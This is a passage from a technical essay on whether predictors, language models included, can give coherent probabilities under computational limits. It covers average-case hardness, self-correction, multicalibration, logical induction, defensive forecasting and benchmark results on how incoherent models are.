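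The questioner now runs the procedure on $F$. If the procedure succeeds, it has found a formula on which it fails. If it fails, $F$ is itself such a formula, because $F$ is satisfiable. Either way, the questioner can ask the predictor the procedure's questions about that formula, and at least one answer will be off by ½ or more. So someone who has the predictor and somewhat more computing time can easily find failures, even when they are very rare under every distribution the designer considered.

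A questioner in Pessiland could pose questions that defeat every fast predictor, but would have trouble knowing which side of a bet to take. The questioner couldn't count on a small advantage in computing time either. *Fine-Grained Complexity in a World without Cryptography* (2025) shows that many popular problems thought to be only polynomially hard become easy on average if one-way functions don't exist.

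If one-way functions exist, the earlier question about $F(u)$ and $r$, where $F$ is again a one-to-one one-way function, is a simple example. The questioner picks $u$ first and so knows the answer, but no fast predictor answers correctly noticeably more than half the time. Assigning ½ to both the statement and its negation is incoherent with the evidence, because the evidence implies one of the two.

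Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania, but that doesn't make ordinary questions hard. People routinely solve large NP problems in scheduling and chip design while relying on encryption that assumes other NP problems are hard. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that if any NP problem is hard on average, then every NP-hard problem is hard under some distribution that a computer can sample, though that distribution may be very unnatural.

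### Random 3-SAT

Random 3-SAT is a more natural distribution that many researchers believe is hard. Each condition consists of three facts picked at random from $n$, each negated with probability ½. The condition holds if at least one of its three parts is true, so any given world satisfies it with probability 7/8. Above about 4.26 conditions per fact, there is almost never a world that satisfies them all.

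Suppose a model gives a probability of 1 to each of $250n$ random conditions. The chance that a given world satisfies at least 90% of them is at most $e^{-0.76n}$. There are $2^n\approx e^{0.69n}$ worlds, so for large $n$ almost certainly no world does. The model's probabilities are therefore badly incoherent on nearly every such list, since a bettor who sells the model an equal stake in every condition collects 1 and pays out at most 0.9, for an arbitrage profit of at least 0.1.

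Proving this for a particular list is much harder. A heuristic could output "no world satisfies 90% of these" every time and be right on nearly all random lists. An errorless algorithm must prove that no such world exists, which researchers call strong refutation. In betting terms, it must prove that the bettor's Dutch book works. In 2002 Uriel Feige conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for most random lists with a fixed number of conditions per fact, however large that number is. According to *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026), the known polynomial-time methods need about $\sqrt n$ conditions per fact for a list with $n$ facts, or about 1,000 for a million facts, ignoring smaller factors.

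The difficulty resembles the failure of local coherence checks. Suppose that in each condition exactly one or all three of the parts are true, with the four possibilities equally likely. Every condition then holds, but any two parts of a condition look like independent coin tosses, so a check on pairs finds nothing wrong. *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP* (2017) proves that, for this reason, a powerful general method called sum of squares needs at least about $\sqrt n$ conditions per fact to refute them in polynomial time.

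As algorithms are allowed more time, they can gradually work with fewer conditions per fact. Raghavendra, Rao and Schramm (2016), in *Strongly Refuting Random CSPs Below the Spectral Threshold*, give algorithms that work with about $n^{1/4}$ conditions per fact in time roughly $e^{\sqrt n}$. According to *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013), short proofs that no world satisfies every condition exist once there are about $n^{0.4}$ conditions per fact, but there was no known polynomial-time way to find them at that density.

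The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not refute Feige's conjecture, because the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time. For random 3-SAT near 4.26 conditions per fact, Dias and Lima (2026) calculate in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* that OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain over trying every world unless $\log_2 n$ exceeds $5\times10^{11}$. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it still plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. But conjectures about typical difficulty can be wrong too. Chan and Xu disproved the quantum version of Feige's conjecture by finding a polynomial-time strong refutation for quantum random 3-SAT at a fixed density.

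This kind of hardness would also limit what a predictor can learn. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) explains that if suitable versions of random $k$-SAT, with $k$ facts per condition, are hard, then no efficient algorithm can learn from examples every rule of the form "these facts together, or those facts together, or …".

### Making a mostly correct program reliable

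For some functions, good average performance gives good worst-case performance. One example is the function $f$ that equals 1 when a fixed subset of the bits in a string $x$ contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If we add bit by bit without carrying, $f$ is linear, meaning that $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$.

Suppose a program $P$ computes $f$ but errs on 1% of strings, and an adversary picks an $x$ on which it errs. We draw a random string $r$, run the program on $x+r$ and on $r$, and compute

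$$P(x+r)-P(r).$$

If both outputs are right, the result is $f(x)$ because $f$ is linear. The string $r$ is uniformly random, and so is $x+r$, whatever $x$ is. Each output is therefore wrong with probability 1%, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%.

We can repeat this with fresh random strings and take a majority vote. Three repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong result to at most 0.12%. Eleven repetitions, which take 22 runs of the program, reduce it to less than 3 in 100 million. These figures hold for every $x$, because the adversary chooses $x$ but not $r$. The method works whenever the program errs on fewer than 25% of strings, since each repetition is then right more than half the time.

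Computer scientists call this property random self-reducibility. If an algorithm can also check candidate answers quickly, it can start from a much less accurate program. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) shows how to do this for the product of a matrix $A$ and a vector. The method turns a program that is right with probability only $\alpha$ on random inputs into one that is right on every input with probability $1-\delta$, using an amount of computation that grows like $\frac1\alpha\log\frac1\delta$. The final step computes the vector's products with $A+X$ and $X$, for a random matrix $X$, and subtracts the second from the first.

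*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists other problems with worst-case to average-case reductions, including discrete logarithms, some lattice problems and the permanent, which appeared in the earlier example of workers and jobs. To find the permanent of a ten-by-ten table $M$, we pick a random table $R$ and ask the program for the permanents of $M+R$, $M+2R$, ..., $M+11R$, working modulo a large prime. Each of these tables is uniformly random. The permanent of $M+tR$ is a polynomial of degree 10 in $t$, so eleven values determine it, and its value at $t=0$ is the permanent of $M$. If the program errs on 1% of tables, the chance of a wrong result is at most 11% before any majority vote.

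So at least one family of probability questions has a randomising map. But the map's queries contain arbitrary remainders modulo a prime, which no longer describe workers and jobs, and the answers must be exact.

### Testing consistency with random checks

Self-correction assumes that the program is close to some linear function. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced a way to test this assumption without knowing the correct answers. The test draws random strings $x$ and $y$ and checks whether $P(x)+P(y)=P(x+y)$.

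Let $d$ be the share of strings on which $P$ differs from the closest linear function. For each linear function $\ell$, let $c_\ell$ be the share of strings on which $P$ agrees with $\ell$ minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers sum to 1, and the largest of them is $1-2d$. The chance of passing one check is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sum_\ell c_\ell^3\ \le\ \tfrac12+\tfrac12\max_\ell c_\ell\ =\ 1-d.$$

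A program that differs from every linear function on at least 1% of strings therefore fails each check with probability at least 1%, so it passes 300 independent checks with probability at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. If a program passes them all, we can be fairly confident that it agrees with some linear function on more than 99% of strings. Self-correction then gives that function's value on every string, though it might still be the wrong function.

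In the linearity test, checking three answers at a time can show that all the answers are consistent, except for a small share of errors. Such checks could not show this for the large random network of "differ" statements. They work in the linearity test because they link each string to every other string.

### Randomising a question in English

A similar map for questions in ordinary language would have to turn any question, however odd, into queries that each look typical when taken alone. The answers to those queries would also have to determine the answer to the original question.

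The law of total probability meets only the second condition. For any statement B, the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B", so we could draw many random Bs and take the median of the sums. But if A concerns an obscure lawsuit on which the model is unreliable, then "A, and it rains in Oslo tomorrow" and "A, and it stays dry in Oslo tomorrow" concern the same lawsuit. Both compound questions contain A in full, whereas the string $x+r$ contains no information about $x$. The same error can therefore recur for every B, and the median would preserve it. Rewording the question can average out errors that depend on the wording, but not errors that depend on the subject.

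"Exactly one of A and B is true" comes closer. If B is a uniformly random set of worlds, then the set of worlds in which exactly one of the two holds is also uniformly random, whatever A is. When every answer is simply true or false, this is linear addition again, and the answers to the two queries determine whether A is true. However, almost all sets of worlds take far too long to describe, and if B is short enough to write down, the compound question again reveals A. The method also fails for probabilities between 0 and 1, since

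$$P(\text{exactly one})=P(A)+P(B)-2P(A\text{ and }B),$$

and the last term requires another question about A.

Expected values are additive, so we could find the probability of A by asking for the expected payoff of a random lottery over worlds, asking again after adding a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and subtracting the first answer from the second. But to hide the ticket, we would need the lottery's payoffs to vary far more widely, say from 0 to 1,000. A 1% error in an expected payoff of 500 is 5, five times the largest possible probability.

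These attempts don't rule out a cleverer map, but there is no obvious candidate. Without one, we have no general way to use a model's reliability on typical questions to compute reliable answers to unusual ones.

### Can NP problems be hard only in rare cases?

The corresponding question in complexity theory is whether Heuristica is possible. To rule it out, researchers would have to show that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, some of them are hard on average. The natural approach is a reduction that turns any algorithm that works on typical inputs into one that works on every input.

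Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed in 1993 why the simplest reductions probably don't exist. Suppose satisfiability had a map like the one for linear functions, which chooses all its queries before seeing any answers and makes each query, taken alone, a typical formula. Let $p$ be the share of typical formulas that are satisfiable. To prove that a formula E is unsatisfiable, we could run the map on E many times and attach a satisfying world to every query that has one. A cheat could leave out worlds but couldn't invent them for unsatisfiable queries, so cheating would push the share of queries with satisfying worlds visibly below $p$. Anyone who knows $p$ could therefore check the worlds, trust most of the answers, and conclude that E is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula and every incoherent list of judgments would then have a short proof, which most researchers believe is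 false.

Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to all reductions that choose their queries in advance and work with any algorithm that is right on typical inputs. The same obstacle applies to a randomising map for questions with evidence, if its queries are NP questions. It doesn't apply to the permanent, because there is no known short proof of a permanent's value. The remaining possibilities are reductions that choose later queries based on earlier answers, and reductions that rely on the average-case algorithm being efficient.

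Shuichi Hirahara has made progress with the second kind. He studies problems about the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. In 2018 he showed that if a certain approximate version is hard in the worst case, then it is hard on average, under an assumption about removing randomness from algorithms. *Cryptographic Implications of Worst-Case Hardness of Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2026) points out that this is hardness for errorless algorithms, which may refuse to answer but never answer wrongly. The result therefore limits predictors of that kind, but leaves open whether a predictor that may err could do well on nearly every input.

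In 2021 Hirahara proved a broader result about the polynomial hierarchy, which contains NP and also problems that alternate "there is" with "for all", such as finding a winning strategy in a game with a fixed number of moves. If every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then algorithms can solve all of them in the worst case in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$. The algorithms of October 2026 are slower. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends them from 3-SAT to nondeterministic computation in general, but with an exponent of order $n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which is larger than Hirahara's.

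Goldberg and colleagues identified in October 2026 what it would take to replace Hirahara's bound with polynomial time. They study two versions of a task in which an algorithm must distinguish strings that a short program can produce in time $t$ from strings that no short program can produce even within a longer time limit. The programs may call a solver for problems in the hierarchy. In the first version, the longer limit is a polynomial in $t$, and fast algorithms exist exactly when the whole hierarchy is easy on average. In the second, the longer limit is $t$ plus a polynomial in the string's length, and fast algorithms exist exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Excluding the hierarchy's version of Heuristica is therefore equivalent to showing that a fast algorithm for the first version yields one for the second. Goldberg and colleagues also prove that no argument can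 show this if it would remain valid when every algorithm could use the same extra subroutine, which rules out many standard techniques.

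## Which guarantees hold against every questioner with limited computing power?

Someone with a copy of a predictor and somewhat more computing time can find questions on which it fails. Several guarantees become possible if we fix a limit on the computing power used by the questioner's tests and give the predictor more than that.

### Calibration on every group a test can find

A classifier with a low overall error can still have a high error on one group. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) describes a classifier that predicts whether people will repay a loan. Its predictions are correct for 99% of the majority. It predicts default for everyone in a minority that makes up 10% of the population, although 40% of them would repay. The overall error is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.4=0.049$, or about 5%.

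In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration. It applies to a family of groups, such as all groups of questions that a small decision tree can pick out. A predictor is $\alpha$-calibrated on a group if, for every value $v$, the share of true statements among the group's questions that get the answer $v$ is within $\alpha$ of $v$. It is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the family, including overlapping groups. The formal definition exempts values that only a few members of a group receive, and *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) notes that the existence proof for simple multicalibrated predictors depends on such an exemption.

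The questioner here may study the predictor before picking any group in the family, but the questions within that group still come from the original distribution. The guarantee covers averages over groups and applies as soon as training ends.

Multicalibration can expose incoherence that ordinary calibration misses. Kato's calibrated but incoherent predictor is always right about "will it happen?" and always answers 0.5 to "will it fail to happen?" Suppose the family of groups being checked includes the failure questions whose matching "will it happen?" question got the answer 1. Every event in that group happens, so the predictor's answer of 0.5 to the failure questions is off by 0.5.

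### Correcting one group at a time

The correction algorithm can start with an answer of ½ to every question. It looks for a group in which the answers within some range are too high or too low by more than $\alpha$ on average. It shifts those answers by their average error $c$ and repeats the search until no such case remains.

If the shifted answers belong to a share $\beta$ of all questions, the expected squared distance from the true probabilities falls by $\beta c^2$, which is more than $\beta\alpha^2$. That distance is at most ¼ at the start and can't fall below zero. If the algorithm ignores cases with a share below $\beta$, then

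$$\text{number of corrections}\le\frac{1}{4\beta\alpha^2}.$$

For $\alpha=0.1$, this allows 2,500 corrections if the smallest case covers 1% of the questions, and 25 million if it covers one in a million. Rare groups also need more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one group's average error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 185 examples from that group. For a one-in-a-million group, this requires about 185 million examples in total.

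Each correction adds a small rule to the predictor, such as "if the question is in this group and the answer is near 0.6, subtract 0.12". If circuits of size $s$ can recognise the groups and each group has at least a share $\gamma$ of the questions, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor of size $O(s/\alpha^4\gamma)$ exists, however complicated the true probabilities are. The algorithm can also correct an existing model without making it less accurate.

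Finding the next group to correct can be the hard part. Trying every group takes time proportional to the number of groups, which is very large for a rich family. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this search is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that correlates with the data whenever some rule in the family does.

### Outcomes that no test can tell apart

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describe the same aim as a game. A test $A$ receives a question $x$ and an outcome. The outcome is either the real one, $y$, or a simulated one, $\tilde y$, which is 1 with the probability $f(x)$ that the predictor stated. The predictor passes if no test in a given class accepts real outcomes noticeably more or less often than simulated ones. For a test that sees only the question and the outcome, the difference is

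$$\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]=\mathbb{E}\big[(A(x,1)-A(x,0))(y-f(x))\big].$$

The right-hand side is the correlation between the predictor's error and an efficient test. This correlation must also be small for an optimal polynomial-time estimator.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a predictor, using the example of a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival. At the lowest level, the board sees patients' files and outcomes. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each of those patients. At the third, it can query the predictor about any patient, including invented ones. At the highest, it can read the predictor's code.

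The second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, and a predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ can pass tests of size $s$ to within $\varepsilon$. But a coherence check compares at least two answers. If each record contains only one question, the board has to query the predictor for the other answers, which requires the third level.

That level requires a much larger predictor. A correction based on such a test must run the previous version of the predictor on each extra query, and that version contains earlier corrections that do the same. With $q$ queries per test, the known construction has size $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. If each correction doubled the predictor's size, 100 corrections would multiply it by about $10^{30}$. Dwork and colleagues also prove, under plausible assumptions, that no construction at the top two levels can keep the predictor's size polynomial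 in both the tests' size and $1/\varepsilon$.

If a predictor received the whole set of linked questions at once, a test could check all the answers without extra queries. This doesn't help when people ask related questions in separate sessions.

### One predictor for many shifts

Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that multicalibration also protects against many unknown shifts in the question distribution. A predictor trained only on the old questions still gives a nearly correct average answer under a broad class of such shifts, a property they call universal adaptability. *Multi-CATE* (2024) explains that most earlier methods assumed the shift was known at the time of the estimate.

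The reason is short. Let $w(x)$ be the density ratio of a question, and suppose the shift changes how common questions are without changing how likely each one is to be true. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[f-y]=\mathbb{E}_D[w\,(f-y)].$$

If $w$ is one of the tests, the right-hand side is already small. In the earlier shift, medical questions rise from 2% to 10% of the total and nothing else changes, so the ratio is 5 for medical questions and about 0.92 for all others. If the error's correlation is at most 0.001 with both the constant test and a test for medical questions, the average answer after the shift is off by at most 0.005. This holds even if individual answers are typically off by 0.3, although multiplying the average error size by 5 would then give no guarantee.

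*HappyMap* (2023) describes the covered shifts using a classifier $\sigma$ that estimates the probability that a question comes from the old distribution. In an equal mix of old and new questions, the density ratio is $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$, so $\sigma=1/6$ means a ratio of 5. The guarantee covers any shift that can be described by a $\sigma$ in the chosen class. For other shifts, a theorem in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) adds a term for the distance between the true ratio and the nearest ratio that the class can express.

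A class of tests that can express the shift may still not be enough. Suppose the new medical questions all concern rare diseases, which used to make up one in 5,000 questions. If every answer about rare diseases were too high by 1, the errors would have a correlation of 0.0002 with a test for rare diseases, which is within a tolerance of 0.001. After the shift, when rare diseases make up 10% of the questions, the same errors would put the average answer off by about 0.1.

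Universal adaptability also doesn't cover changes in the probability that a statement is true given the question. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that no single predictor is best for every new distribution after such a change, and instead uses groups defined jointly by questions and outcomes. Moving from the archive of failed and surviving banks to ordinary use changes this probability, because the wording of a question is no longer evidence about the answer.

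For coherence, universal adaptability adds little to the density-ratio bound. Using the violation itself as a test keeps the expected squared gap small on the old questions. A shift with a density ratio of at most $W$ then multiplies that expected squared gap by at most $W$, even if the test class cannot express the shift. Universal adaptability matters more for accuracy, because positive and negative errors that cancel before a shift may not cancel after it.

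### A market that no efficient trader can exploit

Multicalibration guarantees little about a question that rarely occurs. Logical induction does not assume a distribution over questions. Its predictor publishes a price for every mathematical statement each day, while a separate process slowly publishes proved theorems. A trader sees the prices so far and buys or sells tickets on the statements. On day $n$, the trader has time polynomial in $n$ to compute a strategy, and the amounts traded must vary continuously with the prices.

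We value the trader's holdings in every world consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. For example, if the price of "1+1=2" stayed at 0.5 forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one ticket a day. The trader's possible loss would stop growing once the proof was published, and each later ticket would earn 0.5. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

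*Logical Induction* constructs a logical inductor in two steps. The first step finds prices at which a single trader can't make a profit. Suppose the trader buys a statement at low prices and sells it at high ones. Because its orders change continuously with the price, there is a price in between at which it does neither. If the trader buys even at a price of 1, or sells even at 0, the trade can't make a profit at that price. A fixed-point theorem extends this to many statements at once.

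The second step combines all efficient traders into one. Trader $k$ joins on day $k$, in copies with budgets $b=1,2,3,\dots$, and the copy with budget $b$ gets weight $2^{-k-b}$. No copy can lose more than its budget, so all of them together can lose at most

$$\sum_{k,b}b\,2^{-k-b}=2.$$

If any one trader's profit grew without limit, the combined trader's profit would too. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that the combined trader gains almost nothing that day and only a finite amount in total, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

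### Violations along a sequence

Suppose an efficient algorithm writes a set of $k$ statements each day, and the axioms prove that exactly one statement in each set is true. *Logical Induction* proves that the sum of the prices of the $n$th set on day $n$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows, so the arbitrage profit approaches zero.

Suppose the market's prices for a set of statements, at most one of which can be true, added up to more than 1.05 on infinitely many days. A trader could sell one ticket on each statement, wait for the theorems to rule out every world in which more than one is true, keep at least 0.05, and start again. By holding only one such set at a time, the trader would limit its possible loss while its total profit grew without limit. The market must therefore keep the sum at or below 1.05 on all but finitely many days, even though the proofs may take extremely long to appear.

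The same holds for any linear relationship that an efficient algorithm can generate. If exactly three of seven statements are true each day, the seven prices eventually sum to about 3, even before anyone can tell which three are true.

The questioner here can be any algorithm that produces the $n$th set in time polynomial in $n$. For each such algorithm, the violation exceeds 0.05 on only finitely many days, so the guarantee involves no averaging. But those days can differ between algorithms, and there is no day after which the violation stays at or below 0.05 for all of them.

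The market that *Logical Induction* constructs is badly incoherent every day. It gives a nonzero price to only finitely many statements, so some logical truth always has a price of 0, and the arbitrage profit on that statement is 1, the maximum possible. A questioner with limited computing power can't keep finding such statements, because the market eventually assigns high prices to the truths that any given efficient algorithm generates.

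Even on an efficient sequence, we can't be sure that the prices are reasonable on a particular day. If we take a logical inductor and set every price to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because one day's mistakes give a trader only a finite profit. The same is true if we set every price to 0 for the first million days.

We also can't compute, in general, how long to wait. Suppose a program could name, for every theorem and every threshold below 1, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. We could then decide whether any statement is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day when the price is not above a threshold, even though the day named for that threshold has passed. If the statement isn't provable, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for a theory that can describe computations.

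### Questions about the predictor's own answer

No price is right for the statement "the price of this statement on day $n$ is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, the statement is true and too cheap; otherwise it is false and too expensive. A trader who could buy below 0.5 and sell at or above it would make about 0.5 or more every day, whatever the price.

The continuity requirement rules this trader out. Strategies can't switch abruptly at 0.5, so the market can settle on a price too close to 0.5 for efficient traders to tell which side it is on. *Logical Induction* proves that the price converges to 0.5, or to 0.8 if the statement uses 0.8 instead.

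By the earlier result, every computable predictor still fails on some question about itself. Once day $n$'s price is fixed, the statement is either true or false, so a price near 0.5 is off by about 0.5. An observer who reads the exact price can tell whether it is too high or too low. The guarantee is that no permitted trader can make an unlimited profit from such errors.

### Uniform coherence and bounded inductive rationality

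In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) proposed an early version of uniform coherence. Besides the condition on linked triples described earlier, uniform coherence requires the probability of a contradiction to approach 0, and probabilities to converge along any efficient sequence in which each statement implies the next. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the condition on triples is enough to cover linked sets of any fixed size. Their proof joins two of the statements with "or", which reduces a larger set to smaller ones.

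Uniform coherence doesn't require a predictor's probabilities to match how often similar statements are true. For example, a predictor that can't compute a distant digit of π should give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%, but a uniformly coherent predictor might not. In *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reported separate methods for learning logical relationships and for learning these frequencies, and the methods seemed hard to combine. The announcement also uses the later name for uniform coherence, inductive coherence.

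Logical induction does both. If the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 0.3 for one distant digit after another, a trader could profit by selling tickets at 0.3, because only about a tenth of them would pay out.

In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed bounded inductive rationality, an alternative that concerns decisions instead of prices for every statement. An agent faces a series of decision problems, and each efficiently computable hypothesis can recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent must keep testing the hypotheses and follow those whose predictions prove correct. The decision problems can be bets on digits of π or games against opponents who predict the agent's choices.

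The agent learns to value a lottery at its expected reward when the lottery looks random to the agent, much as a logical inductor learns frequencies. But the criterion applies to the rewards of the options the agent takes and doesn't directly require its probabilities for a statement and its negation to sum to 1, so it is a weaker guarantee of coherence than logical induction.

### When an adversary also picks the outcomes

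In online forecasting, an adversary may choose each question and its outcome after seeing all the earlier answers, so there is no distribution to average over. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) defines multicalibration error for this setting by adding up the errors within each group and range of answers over the whole sequence.

A forecaster that doesn't randomise can't always be calibrated. The adversary can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below ½ and prevent it otherwise, so the observed frequency is 1 for forecasts below ½ and 0 for all others.

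Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve long-run calibration against an adversary by randomising its forecasts. The adversary may know the forecaster's method but has to fix the outcome before the forecaster makes its random choice. If the forecaster picks randomly between 0.49 and 0.51, the adversary can't make the outcome depend on which one it picks. The forecaster can then adjust the two values and their probabilities in response to past errors.

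Defensive forecasting, which Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced in 2005, needs no randomness if the tests are continuous. Like the logical induction algorithm, it looks for an answer at which a bettor can't gain. Juan Carlos Perdomo and Benjamin Recht revived the approach in a 2025 tutorial and used it to derive simple algorithms for calibration and other prediction problems.

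A version with $N$ tests shows how it works. Each test $h_j(x,p)$ lies between −1 and 1 and varies continuously with the answer $p$. Let $E_j$ be the running total of $h_j(x,p)(y-p)$ over past questions. For a new question $x$, the forecaster computes

$$B(p)=\sum_j E_j\,h_j(x,p)$$

and gives an answer at which $B(p)=0$. If $B$ is positive for every $p$ it answers 1, and if $B$ is negative for every $p$ it answers 0. In all three cases, $B(p)(y-p)$ is at most zero whether $y$ turns out to be 0 or 1.

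The sum of the squared totals then changes by

$$2B(p)(y-p)+\sum_j h_j(x,p)^2(y-p)^2\le N.$$

After $T$ questions the sum of the squared totals is at most $NT$, so no single total exceeds $\sqrt{NT}$ in size. This holds even if the adversary has unlimited computing power and sees the current answer before choosing the outcome. The only computational requirement is that the forecaster can compute the tests.

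With 100 tests and a million questions, each total error is at most 10,000, an average of 0.01 per question. The average error is at most 0.1 for a group that came up 100,000 times, but for a group that came up 10,000 times or fewer, the bound is 1 or more and guarantees nothing.

Coherence follows on average. Suppose half of the million questions are statements, the other half are their negations, and the tests include one for each half. Across the 500,000 pairs, the average sum of the two answers is then within 0.04 of 1. Any one pair could still sum to 1.5 if the sums of other pairs offset the excess.

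Passing the tests may guarantee little about any single forecast. In an extreme case, the only test is the constant 1, and the adversary makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below ½ and prevents it otherwise. After its first forecast, the forecaster alternates between 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every time. It still passes the test, because its average forecast and the average outcome both approach ½. Adding continuous tests for different ranges of forecasts would push the forecasts towards ½, but each would still be off by about ½.

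The calculation also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before the next question, but mathematical answers can take much longer. *Logical Induction* gives an example with blocks of 1, 10, 100 and more statements, where all the statements in a block share one answer that is hard to compute. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each statement. But each block, once complete, makes up about 90% of the statements so far, so the share of true statements keeps swinging between high and low. A logical inductor still learns to answer about 50%, because in the relevant theorem its probabilities are evaluated on bets spaced far enough apart for the answers to arrive in between.

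| Guarantee | Who chooses the questions | What becomes small | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multicalibration | The questioner picks a group from a fixed family, and the original distribution supplies its questions | The average error within each group and range of answers | After training, with enough examples from each group |
| Outcome indistinguishability | The original distribution, plus any follow-up queries that the tests may make | The difference in how often each test accepts real and simulated outcomes | After training |
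| Logical induction | Any algorithm that writes the $n$th linked set in time polynomial in $n$ | The violation on the $n$th set on day $n$, without averaging | After finitely many days, with no computable general limit |
| Defensive forecasting | Anyone, including an adversary who also picks the outcomes | The total error on each test, divided by the number of questions | From the first question, but useful only once questions far outnumber tests |

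## How coherent are language models on ordinary questions?

The best current language models are close to coherent on linked questions that researchers sample without looking for failures. They typically miss coherence by a percentage point or two when the prompt contains all the relevant evidence. The gaps are much larger when a model has to find its own evidence or form its own judgment, and a few sets of linked questions can account for much of the average gap.

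### Identities and ten checks

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. They combined the answers into expressions that equal zero for any coherent set, including

$$P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)-P(A\text{ or }B)$$

and

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B).$$

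Expressions with more plus signs than minus signs averaged above zero, as they do for people. The larger models, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, produced values closer to zero than the smaller models in their families.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern by supposing that each answer is a coherent probability pulled towards ½. Suppose a model reports 80% of the coherent probability plus 0.1. The four extra 0.1s cancel in the expression with two plus signs and two minus signs, so it stays at zero, while the other expression comes out at 0.1. A researcher who tested only the expression that stays at zero would miss the distortion, although it affects almost every answer.

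Paleka and colleagues used ten checks, which cover negation, rewording, one statement implying another, four combinations of "and" and "or", and three rules for conditional probability. A set of linked statements fails if it scores at least 0.01 on their logarithmic measure, roughly the score for giving a statement a probability of 0.50 and its negation 0.60. They tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, mostly on 5,000 sets each.

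OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the strongest reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting platforms and 52% of questions written from news articles. Its average score on the platform questions was 0.07, about the score a model would get for assigning 0.50 to a statement and 0.75 to its negation. It failed the check on "and" less often, in 24% and 23% of cases respectively. The figures for combined questions cover only plausible combinations because of the relevance filter described earlier.

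They also compared coherence with accuracy, measured by the Brier score (the average squared error). Across forecasters, the correlation between the two measures, with all ten checks combined, was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. For one of the conditional checks it was 0.92 and 0.71, and for negation it was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Part of this is explained by better models tending to be better at everything. Error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, not much lower than those for the combined checks.

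*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast made it more coherent on most checks but less coherent on negation. Its negation score, where lower is better, rose from 0.043 to 0.063.

Newer forecasting systems still give inconsistent probabilities. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 system that searches the news before it answers. For questions from a public forecasting benchmark, another model wrote negations, sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and chains of events in which each implies the next. The probabilities of a question and its negation should sum to 1, but the squared gap between their sum and 1 averaged 0.047, a typical gap of 0.22. For the sets of alternatives, whose probabilities should also sum to 1, the typical gap was 0.47.

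The earlier bound on excess error implies that an average squared gap of 0.047 requires an average excess error of at least 0.012 over the two forms of the question. The system's Brier score was 0.152, so this much incoherence would be hard to detect from accuracy scores alone. Part of the gap may arise because the system researches each question separately, so it may answer a question and its negation from different articles.

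### When all the evidence is in the prompt

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, removed that difficulty by putting the same records into every prompt. Each item involves a target event $X$ and a hidden fact $z$ that the model has to infer. By the law of total probability, coherent answers must satisfy

$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

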